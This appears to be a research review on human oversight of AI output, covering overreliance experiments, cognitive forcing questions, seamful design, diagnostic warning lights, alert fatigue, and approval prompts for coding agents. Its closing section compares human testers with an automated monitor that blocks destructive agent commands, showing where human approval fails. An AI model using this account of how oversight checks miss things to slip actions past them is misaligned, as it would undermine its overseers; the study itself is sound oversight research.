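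| Measure | Order of the groups | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Assumptions highest, then combined, no questions, what-if | Assumptions higher than what-if |
| Overreliance | Assumptions lowest, what-if highest | Assumptions lower than what-if |
| Underreliance | Assumptions lowest, then combined, what-if, no questions | None |
| Workload of the whole task | Similar in all groups | None |
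| Mental effort of the questions | Assumptions lowest, what-if and combined similar | Assumptions lower than combined |
| Helpfulness of the questions | Combined highest | Combined higher than assumptions and what-if |

The paper's abstract describes the assumption questions as the most effective way to reduce overreliance. The main comparisons support only the claim that they worked better than what-if questions. No group that answered questions differed significantly in accuracy, overreliance or underreliance from the group that had no questions.

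The reported effect size implies that overreliance differed by at most about 20 percentage points between the assumption and what-if groups. Even that difference is less certain than it looks, because the test treated every answer as independent. Each participant reviewed three flawed plans, and someone who is careful with one is likely to be careful with the others.

An additional analysis in the paper does allow for repeated answers from the same person, but its adjusted accuracy figures reverse the main ranking, with 33% for assumption questions, 52% for no questions and 58% for what-if questions. These are probably error rates labelled as accuracy, because the same analysis shows people doing better on the flawed plans, while the raw results show them doing worse. If so, adjusted accuracy was 67% with assumption questions and 48% with no questions, a difference that was significant in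 only one of the two tests the paper reports.

The results for underreliance are mildly encouraging. The group with no questions rejected sound plans most often, so there was no sign that the questions made people suspicious of everything. But only two plans were sound, and one was for a 45-word notice that served as a warm-up. The experiment also had no comparison group working without the AI, because every participant had to use it.

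### Why assumption questions did better

Ghosh and colleagues argue that assumption questions suit the structure of a plan. Each step depends on an assumption, which a reader can compare with the task without reconsidering the whole plan. A what-if question, by contrast, requires the reader to imagine a different plan and trace its consequences.

The researchers also interviewed 12 other people who tried both kinds of question. One had skimmed the draft of the product report and did not know how to begin checking it. The assumption question led this person to return to a particular step, which seemed to rely on information the source did not contain. When asked the what-if questions, interviewees often judged whether the existing plan was sound instead of working through an alternative.

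The assumption questions may also have succeeded because they contained more help. GPT-4o had written two possible answers for each step, and one of those for step 5 mentioned a balanced view of positives and negatives, which the draft lacked. The what-if questions followed the same template in every task and contained no such hint. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of thinking about assumptions from the benefit of reading a useful suggestion. Giving ready-made answers to both kinds of question, or to neither, would separate the two.

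This difference matters because the AI that makes a mistake may also write the questions about it. If it has misunderstood the task, its suggested assumptions may contain the same misunderstanding. Questions attached to individual steps also leave a gap, since none of them points directly to a missing step. The researchers did not set out to compare types of error, so the experiment does not show how much this gap mattered for the council minutes.

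#### Why asking both kinds of question did not help

The combined group came second in accuracy, but it was not significantly worse than the assumption group. The evidence suggests that the extra questions brought no visible gain, but it doesn't show that they did harm. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that more questions increased the mental effort and spread people's attention over too many issues.

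The order of the questions may have contributed. The what-if questions always came last, just before people wrote their feedback. Someone who had started to doubt step 5 might then have spent the next minute thinking about a different step that seemed more critical. No group answered the questions in reverse order, which would have tested this explanation.

#### What participants found helpful

The ratings do not support the abstract's further claim that users found the what-if questions more helpful. People who answered both kinds of question gave the highest ratings, and the difference between the assumption and what-if groups was not significant. Of the 12 interviewees, six preferred the assumption questions overall and four the what-if questions.

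The combined questions received the best ratings but did not produce the best performance. One likely reason is that people judge a question by how much thinking it prompts, since nobody tells them which errors they missed. Some interviewees said the what-if questions made them think more deeply, and one of them also found the questions more work than expected. This effort could easily feel like better checking, even if the person was thinking hard about a correct step.

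### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is often a strategic choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. In their account, a person can accept the AI's answer, check it, or do the task alone, and tends to choose the option with the best balance of effort and reward.

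In a simplified version of this account, suppose the AI is wrong with probability *q*, catching an error is worth *V* to the person, and checking costs *C* in time and effort. If a check always finds the error and leads to the right answer, checking is worthwhile when

$$qV > C.$$

Checking also has to take less effort than doing the task from scratch, or the person might as well ignore the AI. This could be why explanations have often failed to reduce overreliance. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, for instance, working through the AI's list of ingredients may have taken about as much effort as studying the photograph.

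#### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 online participants. In the first four, participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall, so participants could check the answer by tracing the path.

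The first experiment varied the size of the maze. On small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance, since people could easily solve the maze themselves. On large mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced overreliance and raised overall accuracy. The researchers had also predicted a reduction on medium mazes of 25 by 25, but did not find one.

The second experiment made the explanation harder to use by replacing the line with written directions, such as "left, up, right". People given directions relied on wrong answers more than people given the line, and about as much as people given no explanation. Both explanations described a complete path, but matching a long list of directions to a maze is tedious.

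The third experiment made errors easier to see. For 15 participants, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. The group was very small, and a real system that could mark its own errors so reliably could usually avoid giving wrong answers. Still, the result suggests that people will reject bad advice when they can see with almost no effort that it is bad.

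In the fourth experiment, participants relied less on the AI's wrong answers when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. By the formula, if an AI is wrong one time in five, a perfect check is worth an average of 10 cents at the higher reward and 0.2 cents at the lower.

In the last experiment, participants could solve a maze alone for a set payment or accept less money to have the AI's help, according to *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). People valued the help more on harder mazes, and valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to follow.

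#### Two ways for friction to change the cost

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing functions can also be understood as changing the effort it takes to check or accept an answer. A forced question can make checking easier by showing the overseer where to look, or it can just make accepting an answer slower. The formula suggests that the delay alone will do little. If the overseer has to answer the question either way, the time it takes gives her no more reason to check the plan.

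Checking is also worth less as AI improves. If the AI in the maze experiment had been right 99% of the time, a perfect check at the 50-cent rate would have been worth only half a cent on average. To keep people checking a very reliable system, a designer would have to make checking much easier or the consequences of missed errors much worse for the person responsible.

### Partial explanations

A designer can also leave out part of an explanation, hoping that people will think as they work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in two experiments. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network in which each link has a numerical length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation,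 a partial explanation or none.

De Jong and colleagues found that partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If the missing information had strongly prompted people to think, partial explanations should have done better than full ones. The theory that people rely less on AI when its output is easier to check predicts the order they found, provided that full explanations made the suggestions easiest to check. For example, someone who can see every number behind a suggested route only has to verify the sum, while someone who sees half of them has to work out the rest.

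The maze experiments included another kind of partial explanation. For 16 participants, the highlighted path stopped where it met a wall, so it was incomplete only when the AI was wrong. These people relied on wrong answers less than people with no explanation did, but not clearly more or less than people who saw the whole path. The gap itself marked the error, which it couldn't do if explanations of right answers were also incomplete.

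In the experiments by de Jong and colleagues, people high in need for cognition benefited more from explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected need for cognition to affect how much explanations helped on the large mazes, but found no such effect. They suggest that the mazes may have been hard enough to tempt even people who enjoy difficult thinking to rely on the AI.

#### How well the cost account predicts the results

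The cost account predicts the results for partial explanations quite well and fits those for assumption questions more loosely. An assumption question directs the reader to one step and may hint at what is wrong with it, which makes checking easier. A what-if question takes effort to answer and may not bring the reader any closer to the faulty step. Adding what-if questions to assumption questions should therefore require more effort and catch few additional errors, which seems to have happened.

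But this explanation came after the results. If what-if questions had done better, a supporter could have argued that they made careless acceptance harder. Ghosh and colleagues did not separately measure how much effort checking took, and the overall workload was similar in every group. A stronger test would be to first tell a separate group that each plan contained an error, time how long they took to find it with each kind of question, and then use those times to predict how often other people would catch the errors unprompted. The lack of an effect on medium mazes also shows that the account does not yet specify how much easier checking has to become to make a difference.

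The account is harder to apply to explanations that don't expose mistakes. A line through a wall is visibly wrong, but a language model can write a fluent justification for a false claim. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a paper on clarifying questions in conversations with language models, cites research in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, while links to sources helped them reject wrong ones. This fits the account if sources make checking easier and persuasive explanations only make it seem less necessary.

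### Provocations

A provocation is AI-written text, shown beside an AI's suggestion, that criticises the suggestion or offers an alternative. *It makes you think* (2025) tested provocations with 24 people who were using AI to draw up shortlists. The system proposed factors for comparing the candidates and added short critiques of its proposals. The study found that the critiques prompted participants to reflect on their choices and think critically about the suggestions. Their reactions depended partly on how urgent and important the task was, how much they knew about it, and whether they could act on the criticism.

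*Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) reports that provocations can make people examine AI output more closely, and discusses tailoring them to particular fields. Its evidence is qualitative, and it leaves measuring the size of the effect to future work. Closer scrutiny is promising, but it does not show what share of errors people catch. *Is That Clear?* cites more direct evidence that questions designed to make people reason about a model's answers can help them recognise flawed claims.

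An experiment on error-catching would also have to show provocations alongside correct answers, to measure any rise in underreliance. The effort-based account suggests that the wording matters too. An overseer can verify "This report omits the complaints about syncing" in a minute, while "Have you considered other perspectives?" takes time to answer and gives her no specific place to look.

When people use AI to generate ideas, friction can be meant to stop them from settling too soon on the AI's proposals, rather than to help them catch errors. With this aim, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, gave six designers AI suggestions with every second word hidden, text that appeared slowly, or ideas expressed as cryptic metaphors. There were no errors to catch, and some of the designers used the fragments and pauses to develop ideas of their own. Welzel and Vincent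 (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, also deliberately included no incorrect suggestions when they studied how far AI suggestions shaped people's writing.

### Questions about AI-written code

Programmers face a similar problem when they accept code they have not examined. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people, and only 25% reported reading every line of AI-generated code thoroughly before running it. Nearly all had at some point accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported this less often, with a correlation of −0.53. These figures rely on memory, and more skilled programmers may both read more carefully and accept fewer bugs for other reasons.

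*I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), a study of four software engineers, found that their engagement with a coding agent declined as their tasks progressed. This suggests that a step meant to prompt engagement should appear where attention tends to lapse, though a sample of four is too small to establish where that happens.

Researchers have tested engagement steps mainly as a way to help people learn. Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which novice programmers worked with AI-generated code. The most effective technique led them through the reasoning step by step before revealing the code. This is useful evidence about keeping novices engaged, but it does not show how many faults an experienced reviewer would catch in an agent's work.

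*To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) presents Clover, a code editor extension that measures this kind of checking during ordinary programming. Clover offers students one line of AI-written code at a time, which makes each suggestion easier to examine. Occasionally it inserts a suggestion that does not fit what the student is trying to do, and records whether the student accepts it. Accepting such a line is evidence of inattention, but it does not prove there is a bug, because the student could later adapt the line into working code.

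*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book-length guide, recommends steps for professional reviewers, such as requiring them to give a reason based on evidence before they accept a high-risk change, and having them name the failure they expect before they see the test result. A reviewer who expects the new code to fail on an empty file, for example, can check whether any test uses one. If none does, passing tests don't show whether the code handles that case. The guide argues against applying the same friction to every change, because a step is worthwhile only if it changes the reviewer's decision where overreliance actually occurs.

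## Seamful design: showing where a system is weak

An overseer who knows where a system tends to fail can check those places closely and spend less time on the rest. Seamful design tries to provide that knowledge by showing users selected seams, so that they can allow for them. A seam is a gap between what a system's designers assumed and how the system works in use.

*Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) gives the example of a map of WiFi coverage in a home. Without the map, people may expect a good signal in every room and discover a dead zone only when a video call drops. The map does not improve the network, but it helps people use it better by showing them which rooms are suitable for a call.

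### Origins in ubiquitous computing

Seamful design comes from ubiquitous computing, the study of computers built into everyday surroundings. Mark Weiser, a founder of the field, called for systems with "beautiful seams". *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Matthew Chalmers and colleagues developed this into a design approach. Chalmers's group questioned whether systems always had to be seamless, and deliberately revealed and used seams. *Undoing Seamlessness* (Hengesbach, 2022) mentions one of Chalmers's maps, which showed network signal strength as coloured tiles on an aerial photograph.

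In a rough contrast by Inman and Ribes, which Hengesbach quotes, seamless design emphasises simplicity and ease of use, while seamful design lets users adapt a system and see some of its complexity and inconsistency. Inman and Ribes denied in 2019 that the two are rivals. No system reveals everything, so designers have to choose what to show. A coverage map, for example, shows where the signal is weak but leaves out how the router works. The choice matters for oversight because a list of every known limitation would bury the one that applies to the case at hand.

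### How a seam differs from a forced step

Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, suggested that awareness of an AI system's imperfections can add "useful cognitive friction". This friction is optional, unlike the steps in the previous two sections. A forced question takes time on every case, even when the AI is right, whereas a seam takes a few seconds to read and slows the overseer further only if she acts on it. It therefore wastes little time when it is irrelevant, but has no effect if she ignores it.

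The previous section's rule is that checking is worthwhile when *qV* > *C*. Suppose that *C*, the effort of checking an answer, is a tenth of *V*, the value of catching an error. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time overall, checking every answer wastes effort. But if it is wrong half the time on one kind of case, checking those cases is worthwhile. An overseer who cannot tell them apart from the rest will reasonably check none of them. A seam gives her a better estimate of *q* for the case in front of her, and may also lower *C* by showing her where to look.

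### Finding the seams in a lending system

In *Seamful XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2022) devised a process for finding seams in AI systems and choosing which to show. They illustrated it with a case based on loan officers' experiences. Nadia, a senior loan officer, uses an AI system that rejects Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers. The system lists the factors behind its decision, and none of them looks wrong to her. But the bank last updated the system in 2020, when applicants could have only three active loans, and new regulations raised the limit to five in 2021. Ahmed has four active loans, which is over the old limit but within the new one.

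Developers, ideally together with users, first identify a possible breakdown by asking what could go wrong when a range of people, not just an ideal user, use the system. In this case, the breakdown is that the system rejects a good customer and the loan officer sees no reason to object. A junior officer might be even less likely to object than Nadia, who knows Ahmed's record.

The team then looks for the seam by asking what the developers could do to *make* the breakdown happen. Ehsan and colleagues took this reversal from a method that engineers use to anticipate failures in fields such as nuclear power. It turns an open-ended worry into a definite problem. To keep the search systematic, the team goes through six stages of the system's life:

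- collecting data;
- training the model;
- testing it;
- entering data once the system is in use;
- using its output;
- updating and maintaining it.

At each stage, the team writes down what the designers expected and what might actually happen. For example, a system trained on North American data could reject good customers when a bank uses it in South Asia. Ahmed's rejection stems from the maintenance stage. The designers expected the system's rules to match current regulations, but it still applies the 2020 limit.

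Finally, the team decides whether to show users the seam. A seam is worth showing if it helps the user act on the AI's recommendation, gives her grounds to reject it, or lets her adapt it to a use the designers did not plan. The outdated limit qualifies because Nadia could point to it and ask for a manual review. Seams that qualify go on a card in the system's interface, and the rest stay hidden. The team can repeat the exercise every few months, since it will not foresee every failure before launch.

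If the bank in the example knows that its software applies an outdated limit, it should update the software. Showing the seam makes more sense while a repair is pending, or when the bank knows the problem only in general terms, for example that the model does not reflect any rule changes since 2020. The process also cannot reveal a weakness that nobody has thought of, and a card listing three weak points may lead a loan officer to assume that everything else is sound.

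Colleagues' experience can expose weaknesses that the designers missed. Ehsan and Riedl (2024) describe a salesperson, Aziz, whose AI pricing tool suggests a price that turns out to be too high for the client. He might have questioned it if the tool had shown him that more than 65% of his peers had rejected its prices, and that a director had sold at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic. A record of colleagues' decisions is less useful when most of them accepted the AI's advice, because they may not have checked it either.

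### What the study with 43 participants measured

Ehsan and colleagues tried the process with 43 people, mostly AI practitioners such as researchers, data scientists and product managers. The video sessions lasted 65 minutes on average. Participants watched an introduction to the lending case, saw a worked example, and then carried out the steps with a researcher's guidance. The researchers gave them four realistic breakdowns and some sample seams to start from. Afterwards, participants discussed what they thought of the process and how they might use it on their own products.

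The study found that the process helped participants foresee harms, trace their causes and think of ways for users to respond. The evidence was what participants produced in the exercise and their own judgements. The study did not measure whether people caught AI errors. Participants did not have to accept or reject a series of AI recommendations, and no comparison group worked without the seams. Ehsan and Riedl later wrote that seamful information can help people rely on AI to the right degree. This is plausible, but the study reports no rates of overreliance or underreliance to support it.

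Lincroft and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of PatchLens with an existing teaching tool, but they measured learning. A chatbot presents its reply as finished text, which hides the fact that the model produces it one word or fragment at a time. PatchLens lets people without technical training see and alter the model's intermediate predictions. The experiment, with 61 non-experts, was inconclusive on how much people knew afterwards. PatchLens did encourage exploration, as 21 of its 32 users wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. A loan officer probably has little use for this kind of seam, because knowing how a model builds a sentence would not tell her which rejection to question.

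A warning about the individual case is closer to what an overseer needs. *Sensible AI* (2022), an early proposal to apply seamful design to AI, suggested that when a doctor looks at a predicted diagnosis, the system could prompt them to view similar cases that turned out to have different diagnoses. The doctor could then look for how those cases differed from the current patient's.

### A traffic light for diagnostic advice

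Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler case-by-case warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with training in AI to two groups. Everyone assessed six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 on each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations.

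One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw two cues, which the researchers call a nudge because they influence a choice without restricting it:

- a figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes;
- a percentage and a coloured light for the particular recommendation, based on the average rating from three AI models.

According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the colour of the light would depend on the average of three confidence ratings for the recommendation, one each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. A general safety warning would stay on screen even when the light was green.

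Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning, much as in the researchers' earlier trial with planted errors. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the cues helped, though the benefit could range from slight to substantial.

#### Where the gain came from

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so it is unclear whether it came from the three with errors. If all of it did, physicians scored about 15 points higher on those three. But a favourable light could also have raised scores on the sound cases by reassuring physicians who would otherwise have rejected good advice. Or the cues could have made physicians warier of all advice, raising scores on the flawed cases more than they lowered them on the sound ones. Separate scores for the flawed and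 sound cases would help distinguish between these explanations.

An average over sound and flawed advice does at least count the harm from any extra underreliance. Friction that merely exchanged one kind of error for the other, as in the invented example in the first section, would not have raised the average. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, an earlier paper by the same group, found that planted errors lowered scores by 14 points, so the cues may recover about half of such a loss. The comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

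The trial also tested both cues together. The case-specific light probably had more effect than the benchmark figure, because the figure was the same for every case and could not help anyone tell a sound recommendation from a flawed one. Half the recommendations in this set contained errors, so any benchmark figure well above 50% would also have overstated their reliability. A trial with four groups, one for each cue alone, one for both together and one for neither, could separate the cues' effects.

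The study's design may also have made the light look more accurate than it would be in ordinary use. An error that a researcher inserts into a recommendation is likely to conflict with the details of the case, so three capable models have a good chance of detecting it. In ordinary use, the errors would come from ChatGPT itself, so GPT-5.1 would be rating advice from the same model, and the other two models might be prone to some of the same errors. If the three models could identify bad advice reliably, a designer could also have the system withhold its answer instead of showing it with a red light.

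### When the signal is wrong

A warning light is another automated system, so people can become complacent about it too. Suppose it turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, nine out of ten red lights mark a real error. If only 5% are wrong, then out of 1,000 recommendations the light would turn red for 45 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones, so about two-thirds of red lights would be false alarms.

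The five wrong recommendations without a red light are a different problem, because the physician now has less reason to check them than before. Let *k* be her catch rate without the light. With it, suppose that the light flags a share *f* of the errors, and that she catches a share *c* of those it flags and *d* of those it misses. The light raises her catch rate only if

$$fc + (1-f)d > k.$$

If a user catches 40% of errors without a warning light, and with it catches 90% of the errors it flags and 10% of the others, the light must flag more than 37.5% of errors to raise her overall catch rate. If it flagged only 30%, her catch rate would fall to 34%, even though each correct warning made her more likely to catch that error.

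*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) provides evidence that sources can wrongly reassure people when they seem to support a model's answer. 46 physicians answered medical questions unaided and then with a language model's answer and its cited sources, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether each source supported the model's answer. When they judged that at least one did, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time but resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time. When they judged that none did, the rates were 34% and 92%.

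The physicians therefore accepted both good and bad advice more often when a source seemed to support it. At these rates, in disagreements where either the physician or the model was right, the physicians would end up right more often with a supportive source than without one only if the model was right more than 57% of the time. The source may not have caused the whole difference, because the physicians judged the sources themselves and may have been readier to find support for answers they were inclined to accept. Even so, the figures show that people may have little protection against a wrong answer that comes with a convincing sign of reliability.

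### Asking physicians to judge the AI's reliability

Trust calibration means adjusting trust in a system to match how reliable it is. A designer can give people evidence to guide this adjustment, as Qazi and colleagues did, or simply ask them to adjust their trust. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) reports a quasi-experiment on the second approach with 20 physicians in Japan.

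The physicians read 20 medical histories based on real patients. Each history came with a list of ten possible diagnoses from an AI system that interviews patients on a tablet in the waiting room. The list included the correct diagnosis in half the cases. Physicians had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether the AI's list contained the correct diagnosis.

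The question did not improve the physicians' diagnoses. Those who had to answer it were correct in 41.5% of cases and the others in 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the correct diagnosis was on the list, they recognised this in 87 of 100 judgements, but when it was missing, they recognised that in only 36 of 100.

Physicians who correctly judged whether a list contained the right diagnosis made that diagnosis 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% for those who misjudged the list. Sakamoto and colleagues report that this link remained after they adjusted for factors such as how common the disease was. Diagnostic skill could explain both results, because a physician who already knows the diagnosis can easily see whether it is on the list. The link therefore doesn't show that better calibration causes better diagnosis.

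The question may even have encouraged trust. After the last case, the physicians who had answered it estimated the accuracy of the AI's lists at a median of 72.5%, compared with 45% in the other group, although the difference was not statistically significant. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that asking people to calibrate their trust without an objective indicator may make them overconfident in the AI.

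The contrast with the traffic-light trial fits the idea that people need new information more than a reminder to be careful. The traffic light gave physicians a reason to doubt one recommendation and not another, while the yes-or-no question left them with the same history and list. But the comparison is weak, because the Japanese study had only enough participants to detect a difference of about 15 points and could easily have missed a gain of 7.6. Its physicians also had only three minutes per case, which left little time to act on any doubts.

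### Confidence figures, cautious wording and disclaimers

Most AI products cannot rely on three other models to rate every answer, but they can show uncertainty with a percentage, a phrase such as "I'm not certain", shading over doubtful passages, or a permanent notice that the AI can make mistakes. Each of these can help an overseer find errors only if it appears more often, or more strongly, when the AI is wrong.

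A percentage meant as a warning may instead make a system seem more intelligent. In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl describe an experiment in which people watched videos of three robots fetching food supplies across a field of boulders and lava. The robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One displayed only unlabelled numbers, its estimates of the value of each possible move. Participants with a background in AI found this robot the hardest to understand but considered it more intelligent, because they associated numbers with logical thinking. Those without such a background took the incomprehensible numbers as a sign of intelligence. A clearly labelled confidence score should cause less confusion, but the result is a reason to test whether users read "82%" as a warning or as proof of rigour. The meal experiment does not settle this, because its main results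 combine participants who saw a confidence percentage with those who saw only an explanation.

An AI system can also convey doubt by offering several answers. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reported that physicians given a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those without AI support (confidence interval −4.0 to 9.0). Physicians given the model's standard output were 5.0 points more accurate (−1.8 to 11.8). Neither gain was statistically significant, and the intervals overlap too much to say which format was better. A list shows physicians that other diagnoses are possible, but they still need a reason to choose between them.

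Shading doubtful passages would direct attention more precisely, which should make checking faster. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or fragment, so software can mark the places where the chosen one had a low probability. But these probabilities partly reflect wording. A model may split the probability between "doctor" and "physician" when the facts are clear, and give a high probability to a false date. An overseer who checked only the shaded passages would miss the date. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to count the errors people catch outside the shading as well as inside it.

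A permanent disclaimer cannot show people which answers to check, because it appears beside right and wrong answers alike. People who take it seriously become more suspicious of every answer, and the formula in the first section shows how quickly that becomes harmful when the AI is accurate. A notice about a specific weakness avoids this problem. For example, "This system does not reflect changes to lending rules since 2020" gives Nadia a reason to question Ahmed's rejection, but not to reopen an application that the new rules do not affect.

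## Approval prompts and how attention to them fades

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. A mistake in any step can do harm before anyone reads the finished work. Many agents therefore show approval prompts, which ask a person to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. An approval prompt is harder to ignore than a permanent disclaimer because the agent waits for a response. However, the person can respond without reading the prompt.

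### What the overseer has to judge

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to clear old test results from a shared folder, and the agent proposes a command that deletes every file more than a month old. Before approving it, she should work out which files it would delete, whether she meant to include them all, and whether she could recover them. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. The practitioners considered the risk and scope of an action, whether it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent, and where it was running.

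An approval prompt may give the user little information about what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a script can look routine when the prompt shows the script's name but not its contents.

She may also see many prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent, describes developers making dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. Most of the commands are probably safe, which makes careful reading hard to justify under the earlier rule that checking is worthwhile when *qV* > *C*. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 15 seconds to check, the programmer spends more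 than four hours for every danger she finds, even if she never misses one. That is worthwhile to prevent the loss of a customer database, but not the loss of a file she could restore in a minute.

Approving an action also has an immediate reward because the agent can continue working, whereas refusing means finding another way to do the work. Because nearly every action is safe, careless approvals rarely cause harm. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described a similar temptation. They quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

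### Habituation to security warnings

Habituation is the fading of attention to a signal that is repeated and seldom matters. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain that the brain forms a model of a signal when it first appears, compares later signals with that model, and responds more weakly the more closely they match. The response partly recovers after a period without the signal.

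The problem appeared in web browsers long before AI agents existed. In a 2009 experiment that Vance and colleagues review, people remembered how they had responded to an earlier browser warning and did the same with a new one, even when the risk was different. In a 2013 experiment, people saw the same message many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its contents changed. However, Chrome and Firefox users in 2013 turned back at most malware warnings, though they clicked through most of Chrome's more frequent warnings about a site's security certificate.

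Laboratory experiments often show people far more warnings in an hour than they would normally see. Vance and colleagues instead followed 102 students for three weeks as they installed apps on their own Android phones. Each weekday, the students had to download three apps from a website and rank them. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and quizzed them on those four. The students also knew they could lose course credit for reviewing too many risky apps.

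Students in one study began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same refused only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in colour, symbols or animation still refused 76%.

The gap of 21 percentage points is good evidence of habituation. The students may have relaxed partly because nothing bad had happened to their phones, but this was true of both groups, so it does not explain why those who saw changing warnings remained more careful. The conditions were also favourable for staying alert. The students saw about five warnings a day, more than a third of which were risky, and had only four items to look for. A programmer supervising an agent may see many times as many prompts, with far fewer dangers among them and no list of what to look for.

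### Overload from clinical alerts

Electronic health records display alerts about dangerous drug combinations and reminders about vaccinations and tests. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to nearly 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, and clinicians overall accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

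The researchers compared two explanations. If clinicians grow used to an alert, they should accept it less often as the months pass. If they are overloaded, those who receive more alerts should accept a smaller share, especially when many of the alerts are uninformative.

The records fitted the overload explanation better. Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit, on average, were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of acceptance. Only one of six newly introduced reminders, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak followed by a decline, and Ancker and colleagues suspect that patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

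This evidence against the simplest account of habituation is not very strong. Six reminders is a small number, and clinicians who already received thousands of alerts a year may have paid little attention to a new one from the start. The link with overload could also have other causes, since patients with several illnesses trigger more reminders and may give clinicians more good reasons to override them. If overload is the main problem, designers should remove uninformative prompts. Changing a prompt's appearance, which helped the students, would do little for a clinician who has no time to read it.

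### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment comparing people with an automated check it had developed to replace most approval prompts in a coding agent. A separate AI model reviews each proposed action and blocks those that appear destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic announced at the same time that the check would become the default for most of its plans.

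A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was interested in how they responded to prompts. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did not run anything dangerous. The vendor recorded each tester's decision, and Anthropic tested the automated check on the same commands.

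The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the check stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the check stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped 6 that the check allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Check stopped the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
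| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

#### What a person would add to the check

If every action had needed approval from both the tester and the check, the two together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%). That is six more than the check alone, a gain of 0.6 percentage points. If each session had contained 50 prompts, the testers would have answered more than 50,000 prompts to stop those six commands. In ordinary work, where most sessions contain no dangerous command, users would have to answer many more prompts for each extra command stopped.

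A second reviewer is most useful when the two reviewers miss different things. Here, the testers refused 15% of the commands the check stopped but only 5% of those it missed. If the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the check missed, not 6. Whatever made those commands hard for the check to recognise apparently made them hard for people too. Even the figure of 943 may be optimistic, because people who know an automated check is running may read their prompts less carefully.

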